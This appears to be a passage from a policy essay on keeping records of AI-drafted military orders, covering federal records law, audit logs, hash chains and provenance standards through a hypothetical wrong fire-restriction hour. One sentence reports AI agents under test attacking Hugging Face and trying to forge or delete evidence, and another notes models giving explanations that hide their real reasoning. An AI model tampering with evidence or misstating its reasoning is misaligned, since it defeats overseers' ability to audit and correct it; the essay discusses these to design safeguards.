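Many Marines may not know about the label. Semper Admin's *Practical AI Use for Marines*, an online guide, says that written products need no formal annotation. It relies on a Marine Corps message about communication staff, but the annotation rules in that message are for images and video. The guide is not an order and cannot override the 2024 guidance, which the Marine Corps was still citing as the standard for verification in January 2026. But a clerk who followed the guide in good faith could fairly answer a charge that he knew he should have labelled the document.

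Pentagon programmers have clearer instructions for using AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must review and approve AI changes to functions that affect safety or security, and teams must record the models and versions they used. None of the published generative AI rules described above requires as much of a captain who uses an AI assistant to draft a restriction on artillery fire.

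### When a machine draft becomes a federal record

The Federal Records Act requires agencies, including the military departments, to document their decisions adequately. Recorded information is a federal record if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and keeps it, or should keep it, as evidence of its actions.

Federal regulations add two conditions for working drafts. The draft must have gone to someone besides its author for an official purpose, such as comment or approval. It must also contain unique information, such as substantive annotations, that helps explain how the agency reached a decision.

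A machine draft in a brigade headquarters usually meets the circulation condition, because the captain sends it to the section chiefs. If nobody changes the draft, it contains nothing unique, since the signed order has the same content. If the fire support officer writes "1800, see division order" beside the wrong hour, the annotated copy is a record because it explains the final text. If he types over the hour in a shared file instead, there may be no annotated copy to keep.

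The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued on 21 August, applies the act to prompts and outputs. A prompt or output probably becomes a record if the agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. Uncirculated rough drafts and answers that the agency never acts on probably don't count.

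The National Archives takes a similar view of audit trails, the logs of what users asked and what the AI produced. A log becomes a record when someone captures it for an investigation, but not simply by being kept inside an AI system. After the shelling on the road, investigators could therefore make the assistant's log a record by copying it, but only if it still existed when they arrived.

Even a machine draft that qualifies as a record might be deleted as soon as headquarters has the signed order. Agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one they used to create a later record, once the later one exists. However, the records schedule that permits this excludes records needed to meet legal obligations or provide evidence of decision-making, and a draft showing where the hours of a fire restriction came from appears to be such evidence. But somebody has to make this argument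 before the draft is deleted, when the order has not harmed anyone and the draft seems unnecessary.

The National Archives applies the same retention period to a finished AI-drafted order as to any other document of its type, and regards the use of AI as secondary.

The U.S. Army memo *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (August 2025) is more demanding. It requires the owners of AI systems to retain all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, as official records. But it also requires them to determine which parts of an interaction qualify as official records, which would be unnecessary if all of them did. Retention periods come from the ordinary schedules, so the exception for intermediary records may apply here too. By its own terms, the memo remains in effect until the Army replaces or rescinds it.

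The memo places these duties on system owners and application owners, so a commander does not break it by signing an order whose draft has been lost. A brigade innovation officer who sets up the unit's tools may be the owner without realizing that he has to keep records. The *Rules of Behavior* for USAi, a federal AI service, instead make each user responsible for managing chats that may be records and exporting them to an agency system. A staff officer who moves between tools could easily assume that someone else is keeping the draft.

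The Army's rule also covers only the prompt, the output and each further exchange with the assistant. If a captain copies the output into a word processor and rewrites it there, the rule doesn't cover those edits, so the system owner can comply fully and still have no record of them.

### Britain and NATO

Other armed forces have adopted similar principles. The British Ministry of Defence published five in 2022, one of which requires clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and defined means of human control throughout their life cycles. In 2024, a ministry directive, JSP 936, turned the principles into duties for the people who develop, buy and use AI systems. It emphasizes making systems dependable rather than recording what a system contributed to a particular order.

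Britain's Public Records Act of 1958, which covers the records of its armed forces, makes the Ministry of Defence responsible for selecting the records to preserve permanently, under the guidance of the National Archives. The Act has no special rule for drafts. American staff officers do have a two-part test for working drafts, though it takes some effort to apply.

NATO's allies agreed on six principles for the use of AI in 2021. One calls for clear human responsibility and accountability, and another combines explainability with traceability. Like the American version, NATO's traceability principle aims to make AI applications understandable and open to review. In a multinational headquarters, a British officer might sign an order that an American captain drafted with AI. Both countries' principles would make people responsible, but they don't specify which of the two officers has to keep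 the draft.

### International statements about human responsibility

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

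The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN resolution in which 163 states had asked for negotiations.

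The talks cover only autonomous weapons, not written orders that a person reads and carries out. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that operators of these weapons may not know exactly what the weapons will strike. The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Earlier in the year, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded complaints that the draft left out wording on traceability that delegations had previously agreed. If states restore that wording, it will apply to autonomous weapons and could influence record-keeping elsewhere only by example.

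The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, covers tools that support decisions as well as weapons, so it includes drafting assistants. Its signatories agree that military AI should operate within a responsible human chain of command, and that people who use or approve such systems should have enough training to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The declaration is the international text closest to the signing officer's situation, but it is a political commitment that no court can enforce.

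The American entries below reflect published texts as of 4 December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Names written orders? | Requires disclosure of AI drafting? | Requires keeping the machine draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon, for weapon systems | No, though it covers commanders who direct the use of such weapons | No | No |
| Pentagon AI principles (2020) | Policy | No | No | No |
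| NSPM-11 | Presidential direction to agencies | No | No | No |
| Marine Corps guidance (2024) | Service guidance | No, but "any document" includes them | Yes, by a label | No |
| Marine Corps GenAI.mil rules (2026) | Service message | No | No | No |
| Army records memo (2025) | Service guidance | No | Only in response to freedom of information requests, for material that qualifies as a record | Yes, but the owner decides what qualifies and schedules set the period |
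| National Archives guidance (2026) | Explains a binding statute | No | No | Only if the draft is a record, and sometimes only until the final order exists |
| UK principles (2022) | Policy | No | No | No |
| UK Public Records Act | Binding statute | No | No | Only if selected for preservation |
| NATO principles (2021) | Political commitment | No | No | No |
| Convention guiding principles (2019) | Political commitment | No | No | No |
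| Political Declaration (2023) | Political commitment | No | No | No |

A commander can order his staff to label AI-drafted orders and keep the machine drafts without waiting for any of these texts to change. An American officer who knowingly ignored that instruction could face a charge under Article 92. A brigade commander already has the authority to write limits on AI drafting into unit procedures, as the Fort Polk captains wanted.

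## What should the record keep of the machine's draft and the human changes?

A commander who orders his staff to keep machine drafts has to tell them what to keep, and can start with what an inquiry would need after a disaster. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal for governing autonomous systems, that an inquiry into civilian deaths may be unable to establish who authorised an attack, under which orders and on what data. If an AI drafted the order, investigators also need to know which words came from a person.

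After the shelling on the road, investigators would ask what the staff gave the drafting assistant, what it wrote, who changed the text, what the commander saw before he signed, and what the battalions received.

### The items to keep

| Item | What to store | What it could settle about the road |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | The exact version of each file the staff gave the assistant | Whether the restriction already ended at 0800 in the captain's copy of the division's order |
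| Prompts | Every instruction, including follow-ups | Whether the captain asked for 0800, or asked the assistant to "simplify the fire restrictions" |
| Model and settings | The model's version, the unit's standing instructions to it, and its settings | Whether other brigades had the same fault with the same version |
| Machine drafts | Every draft, untouched | Whether the assistant wrote 0800 |
| Change record | Old words, new words, name and time | Whether anybody altered the hours |
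| Validator's checks | The lines he compared, and with which document | Whether anybody put the two restrictions side by side |
| Warnings | The text of each warning, who received it and how he responded | Whether the software flagged the mismatch |
| Signed text | The exact file, the signer's name, and when he opened and signed it | What the commander adopted |
| Dispatch log | The file sent, its recipients and the times | Whether the battalion received the version he signed |

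The staff needs every machine draft because a language model's word choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt and documents can produce a time of 1800 on one attempt and 0800 on the next. The settings also matter because some of them control how much the output varies.

The record should include the model's version because a supplier may replace the model between one order and the next. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version was running and under which instructions. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and email threads.

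If a delegate signs "for the commander", the record should also contain the document that authorised him to do so. According to Blycha and colleagues, Australian defence policy already requires the forces to document each delegation of authority over an AI-enabled function and to keep the link between the technology's inputs and outputs traceable.

The record should cover other documents as well as the operation order. The captains wrote for the Modern War Institute that at Fort Polk, every refinement of the plan forced changes to timelines, tasks and matrices. If a staff corrects the time in the order but leaves 0800 in the fire support annex, the battalion has two conflicting times and may use the wrong one.

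### Police reports and the missing first draft

American police forces have already argued about whether to keep machine drafts. Axon sells Draft One, a tool that drafts police reports from recorded audio. At a roundtable, one of its product managers said "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because Axon did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that has campaigned against such tools, published his remarks (EFF, 2025).

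EFF objects that if the AI's draft is not kept, an officer whose testimony contradicts his report could claim that the AI wrote the contradictory part, and it would be hard to prove him wrong. Losing the draft can also hurt an honest officer. Without it, the captain who uploaded the correct division order could not show that the assistant changed the hours.

In October 2025, California enacted SB 524, a law on police reports drafted with generative AI. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* describes it as the first in any US state to make officers disclose that they used AI this way. The police must keep the first machine draft for as long as they keep the official report, and ETO, which summarises AI laws, notes that the draft does not count as the officer's statement. They must also keep an audit trail of who used the AI. One analysis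 for the California Legislature describes a trail that would also name anyone who changed a report, but another records that the Assembly narrowed the audit-trail requirements.

An army that copied California's rules would learn a good deal about where its errors come from, but the rule about keeping the first draft could mislead it when the assistant writes more than one. Suppose the first draft gives the hours correctly, but the captain asks for another with a shorter supply paragraph, and the second draft wrongly gives 0800. If headquarters kept only the first draft and the signed order, it would look as if a person had typed the wrong hour. EFF similarly complains that when a police officer generates a report several times in Draft One, nobody can compare the versions. It also obtained samples of Axon's audit log and found that they revealed little about how officers used the tool.

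### Recording each change

Version control software saves each version of a document, along with who changed it and when, so anyone can compare two versions line by line. The Fort Polk captains called for version control and a single authoritative copy of each product. They thought a brigade that adopted AI without such safeguards would be worse off than one that never adopted it.

They were mainly worried about confusion during planning, but an inquiry needs the same two things. If the captain copies the draft into his own word processor, works on it for an hour and pastes it back, the software attributes forty changes to him at a single moment, even though the fire support officer may have dictated some of them across the table. The staff has to edit the authoritative copy under their own names, which takes discipline that software can't supply.

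Different headquarters will use different software, so they need a common way to describe a document's history. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, offers one. It has three core types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects. The division's order, each machine draft and the signed order are entities, and the staff can also treat a single line as one.
- An *activity* is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as drafting, checking or signing.
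- An *agent* is someone or something that bears some form of responsibility for an activity or an entity. The captain, the validator and the commander are agents.

Standard relations connect the texts to each other and to the people and systems involved. The commander's text is a *revision* of the machine draft if it is a changed version of that draft. The draft is *attributed* to the person or system that produced it. A delegate who signed for the commander *acted on behalf of* the commander.

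Lawyers should be careful with this vocabulary. W3C counts running software as an agent, so a correct record could list the drafting assistant as having "some form of responsibility", although no court could hold it responsible for anything. Under the standard, an agent that delegates work to another also keeps some responsibility for the outcome. That describes a commander quite well, but the definition was written for databases and cannot establish his guilt.

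The standard is more helpful on sources, where W3C warns that using one thing while making another does not establish that the second derives from the first. For example, a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, a log entry showing that the captain uploaded the division's order does not establish that the assistant took the hours from it, so somebody has to compare the line in the draft with the line in the division's order.

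### How a log reveals tampering

After a disaster, the people who made the record may have reasons to change it. A cryptographic hash makes such changes detectable. It is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and altering even one digit of the file produces a different string. If the headquarters stores the hash of the signed order somewhere safe, anyone can later recalculate the hash from the file and compare the two to see whether the file has changed.

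A log can link its entries by including the previous hash in each new one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, calculates the hash of entry *n* in this way:

hash(n) = SHA-256(hash(n − 1), n, contents of entry n)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. Suppose the validator never compared the hours, and after the shelling he edits entry 5 to claim that he did. Entry 5 no longer matches its hash. If he recalculates that hash, entry 6 still depends on the old one, so he would have to redo entry 6 and every entry after it.

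An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every entry. To catch him, the brigade has to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside his control, such as the division. If it does so every hour, he cannot rewrite anything older than an hour without leaving a mismatch.

Public logs of the certificates that identify websites use a more efficient structure called a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash covers the whole log. In a log of 1,024 entries, an auditor needs only ten other hashes to confirm that a particular entry is there. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the technical standard for these logs, describes how the structure can also prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. IETF's *Certificate Transparency*, the earlier version, notes that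 such logs do not stop anyone from issuing a bad certificate, but they help the people affected discover it.

The same limit applies to orders. In the working paper *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes a similar log for AI agents but does not test it. He notes that a matching hash proves only that a file existed by a certain time and has not changed since. It does not prove that the contents are true, that the named person wrote them or that he had authority to do so. If the validator lied when he ticked the box, the log preserves the lie. The log also can't recover an event that nobody recorded, such as a telephone call about the road.

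Brömme warns that the same order saved by two programs may produce two different hashes even if every word is identical, so the headquarters has to choose one standard form for the file before it starts.

The AI should also be unable to alter the log. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brömme cites the independent investigators, who documented attempts to forge, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts. A drafting assistant that only returns text has little opportunity to tamper with records, but one that can open and save files in the headquarters has more, so the brigade should not give it permission to write to the log.

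### The record of the road order

Suppose the brigade keeps every item in the table. Its order runs to 2,400 words, and the log for the afternoon before the evacuation looks like this:

| Entry | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1410 | The captain uploads the division's current order, which forbids fire on the road from 0600 to 1800 |
| 2 | 1412 | He asks the assistant to draft the brigade's order from it |
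| 3 | 1414 | The assistant returns a draft with the hours 0600 to 0800 |
| 4 | 1530 | The fire support officer corrects a grid reference two lines above the restriction |
| 5 | 1645 | The validator marks the fire restrictions as checked, without naming the document he used |
| 6 | 1720 | The commander opens the file |
| 7 | 1731 | He signs it without changing anything |
| 8 | 1735 | The headquarters sends the signed file to the battalions |

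Investigators could establish within minutes that the assistant made the error. The captain gave it the right document and a harmless instruction. The fire support officer edited text two lines away from the hours but did not change them, which suggests he did not notice them, though he may have thought restrictions were the validator's job. The validator would need to explain whether he compared the two orders or looked at only one, because entry 5 does not show which.

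The record is much less informative about the commander. He had the file open for eleven minutes. At 250 words a minute he could have read all of it once, but he could equally have answered the telephone. Here is what the same log would reveal about each of the five commanders who might have signed:

| Signing officer | Likely evidence | Could investigators tell him apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the change | An open file and no edit | Only if he wrote to somebody about it |
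| Let it pass | An open file and no edit | Only if a comment, question or warning proves that he noticed |
| Knew of garbled times | Corrections to earlier orders, and messages telling him about them | Usually, if somebody told him in writing |
| Read with care | An open file and no edit | No |
| Never opened the file | A signature with no earlier opening | Yes, unless he read a paper copy or another officer's screen |

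A commander who wanted the families dead and one who honestly did his best can leave identical records. More detailed logging of the same kind would hardly help. Software that tracked the commander's scrolling could show that the line was on his screen, but he could still say that he read it and thought nothing of it.

A warning would help more. A simple program can compare every time and grid reference in the brigade's order with the division's, and flag for the commander that 0800 does not match 1800. A careful commander would then probably correct the time. One who kept 0800 would have to give a reason, and could no longer plausibly say that he had missed the difference. The record should include the number of warnings as well as their text, because an officer has probably read a single warning he dismisses but has not read sixty that he dismisses in a minute.

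The record should also show what kind of program produced the warning. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a log mark each automatic check as either deterministic or model-based. A deterministic check applies a fixed rule, so investigators can repeat it and get the same result. A second language model asked to "look for problems" may find the hours on one run and miss them on another.

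### Why the share of words changed misleads

A headquarters with complete change records will be tempted to summarise how much human judgment went into an order with a single number, most obviously the percentage of the machine draft that people changed.

If the staff changes 60 words of a 2,400-word draft, the share of words changed is 2.5 percent, even if all 60 are in the paragraph on the weather. Correcting 0800 to 1800 changes one word, or about 0.04 percent. By this measure, an officer who edited the weather paragraph contributed sixty times as much as an officer whose correction of the time would have saved the families.

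A score of zero is just as hard to interpret, because the commander may have read the draft carefully and found nothing to correct, or may never have opened the file. If an army used the percentage to judge its officers, some of them would make trivial edits to raise it, such as replacing "begin" with "commence".

The figure is somewhat useful when a headquarters collects it over many orders. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imaginary hospital whose AI drafts notes that leave out follow-up instructions. The hospital would want to know how often its doctors accepted drafts with minimal edits. In the same way, if one validator has changed nothing in two hundred drafts while his colleagues corrected one in ten, his commander should find out why, although the pattern would not establish whether he checked the road.

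A better measure starts from the lines that decide where people may fire or move. For each of these controlling lines, the record can show where the content came from and who compared it with that source. A summary might then show that a person checked 31 of the order's 34 controlling lines against the division's order, and that the other three had no human source. The commander would know which three lines to ask about. Officers can tick boxes without checking the lines, so this measure can also be abused, but a false tick is a specific statement by a named person, which investigators can test.

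### Asking the machine why

An officer can ask the drafting assistant why the restriction ends at 0800 and save its answer with the order. The assistant might reply that the division expects the civilians to have left by then. This sounds like a reason and could easily satisfy a busy reviewer.

The assistant generates its reply in the same way as the draft, so the reply need not describe the process that led to 0800. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that language models can give plausible reasoning that leaves out what actually influenced their answers. The assistant may therefore have invented an explanation to fit the wrong hour.

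Ojewale and colleagues say that audit trails show the order in which events happened, but not that one caused another. The brigade's log shows that entry 1 came before entry 3, but a reader can't tell from it how 1800 became 0800.

Investigators can learn more by running the model again. If they repeat the captain's request a hundred times and get 0800 in six of the drafts, they know that the fault recurs. They might then remove another passage that mentions 0800 and see whether the fault disappears. Even that would only make one cause of the original error more likely. If a commercial supplier has withdrawn the model, investigators can't run these tests, even with the version number in the record.

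The staff should still keep any explanation the commander saw before he signed, because it is evidence of what he believed. If he read on the screen that the division had amended the hours, he has a much stronger claim that he made an honest mistake.

### What a record costs

The software can save prompts, drafts, changes and openings by itself, so most of the record takes no staff time. The validator's checks do take time. If comparing one controlling line takes twenty seconds, 34 lines take a little over eleven minutes, which is less than one percent of the twenty-three hours that each order took at Fort Polk. For a tasking that a captain drafts in five minutes, the same check would more than triple the total time, and an officer under fire may reasonably refuse to do it.

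Classification is a stronger objection. A full record gathers the division's order, intelligence reports and rejected ideas in one place, so an enemy who obtained it would learn more than he could from the order alone. Brömme proposes keeping the text inside the organisation and sending only hashes outside it. (Hashing a single short line is risky. If the line gave a time of day, an enemy could hash every possible time until one matched. Hashing the whole document avoids this.) *aiAuthZ* deals with old material by erasing the encrypted contents once a retention period ends. The chain can still be verified afterwards, because the hashes cover digests of the contents rather than the encrypted text. But nobody can then read the draft or reconstruct it from a hash, so the families' lawyers could prove little more than that a draft had existed.

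Saving every version of an order's text takes little storage. A forty-page order of 16,000 words takes up roughly 100 kilobytes as plain text, so fifty versions need about five megabytes. Maps and images are far larger, but a system can store each file once and refer to it by its hash, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends.

The connection is a greater worry at the tactical edge, where small headquarters are close to the enemy and have unreliable communications. The Fort Polk captains tell brigades to assume that connectivity will fail. If the assistant runs on a distant server, part of the record may be there too. Blycha and colleagues describe a fictional rescue drone that stores its records while out of contact and sends them back once it reconnects. A headquarters could do the same with its log. But until it reconnects, no one outside the headquarters has a recent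 hash, so an administrator could rewrite the latest entries. A shell that hits the command post could also destroy the record.

If an American division's order misleads a British brigade, the British inquiry may need drafts that the Americans will not release. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organisations exchange signed pointers, which identify a stored record and its hash without revealing the contents. The British could then confirm that the Americans had kept the draft, and that any copy they received matched the original, but they couldn't force the Americans to hand it over.

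The most serious drawback of keeping a record may be that it makes officers less candid. An officer who knows that lawyers will read his comments may stop writing them, settle doubts by telephone, or add a pointless edit to show that he was paying attention. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using such logs to justify surveillance of the system's users. A log that shows every check was passed could also make leaders feel less responsible. Lukas Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* describes how layers of computation and procedural validation can act as a "moral car wash", which lets leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised rather than their own decision.

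Filler nevertheless thinks that records can sharpen accountability. He distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. In his view, an audit trail supplies evidence for holding a commander to account and does not excuse him. He adds that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, while AI systems can record in detail the information they considered and the options they rejected. He is right about the evidence, but his claim about rejected options is doubtful for a drafting assistant. Unless the staff asked for several drafts, any list of options would be another explanation the assistant had generated.

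An army can reduce the record's harm to candour by limiting who may open it, logging each time someone does, and keeping it out of performance reviews. It can also rely mainly on capturing edits automatically, since an officer finds it harder to fake two hours of ordinary editing than to write a reassuring comment.

Army lawyers may share Axon's fear of disclosure, and that fear is reasonable. Suppose the assistant proposes that patrols "eliminate suspected observers" and a section chief strikes the line out. The staff acted correctly, but a newspaper that obtained the draft could report that the brigade had considered shooting suspects. California's rule that a draft is not the officer's statement would help a little in court but would not prevent such a story.

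The argument for keeping the draft is still stronger. The deleted line would be valuable evidence that the section chief was doing his job and that the tool needed repair. In the road case, the draft clears the captain. An army that discards its drafts gives up that protection for its own people, and after civilian deaths, a missing draft would raise more suspicion than most of what it might have contained.

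### A minimal record and a full one

A minimal record contains the source documents, the prompts, the model's version and settings, every machine draft, the signed text and the dispatch log. Software can collect all of it automatically. For the road order, this record would show that the assistant introduced the wrong hours and that they were still in the order when it was signed. It would not show who validated the order or whether the commander opened the file.

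A full record adds each change with a name and time, the validator's line-by-line checks, the warnings and the responses to them, the times the commander opened the file, and hashes stored outside the headquarters. Brömme would choose between these levels by risk, because recording every event in full adds cost and noise and threatens privacy. He would secure each high-impact event immediately and group routine ones into periodic batches.

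Orders that permit or restrict fire near civilians or friendly troops should have a full record, and so should orders on detaining people. Boundaries and phase lines between friendly units should also have one because of the risk of friendly fire. A minimal record is enough for most supply requests, rosters and meeting schedules.

Nobody can perfectly predict which orders will need close checking. A routine supply tasking, for example, may send trucks down the evacuation road at nine in the morning. The brigade can reduce this risk by having the software record every time someone opens or changes an order, which takes no staff time. The validator then needs to check line by line only those orders with controlling lines about fire, detention or the movement of troops near other people. In an emergency, the commander may have to send such an order unchecked. The log should record that he chose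 to do so, and the validator can check the order as soon as it has been sent.

A brigade can test its record during an exercise. The exercise staff plants a wrong time in one machine draft and lets the order go out. Afterwards, an officer from another unit tries to find out, using only the record, where the wrong time came from and who had a chance to correct it.
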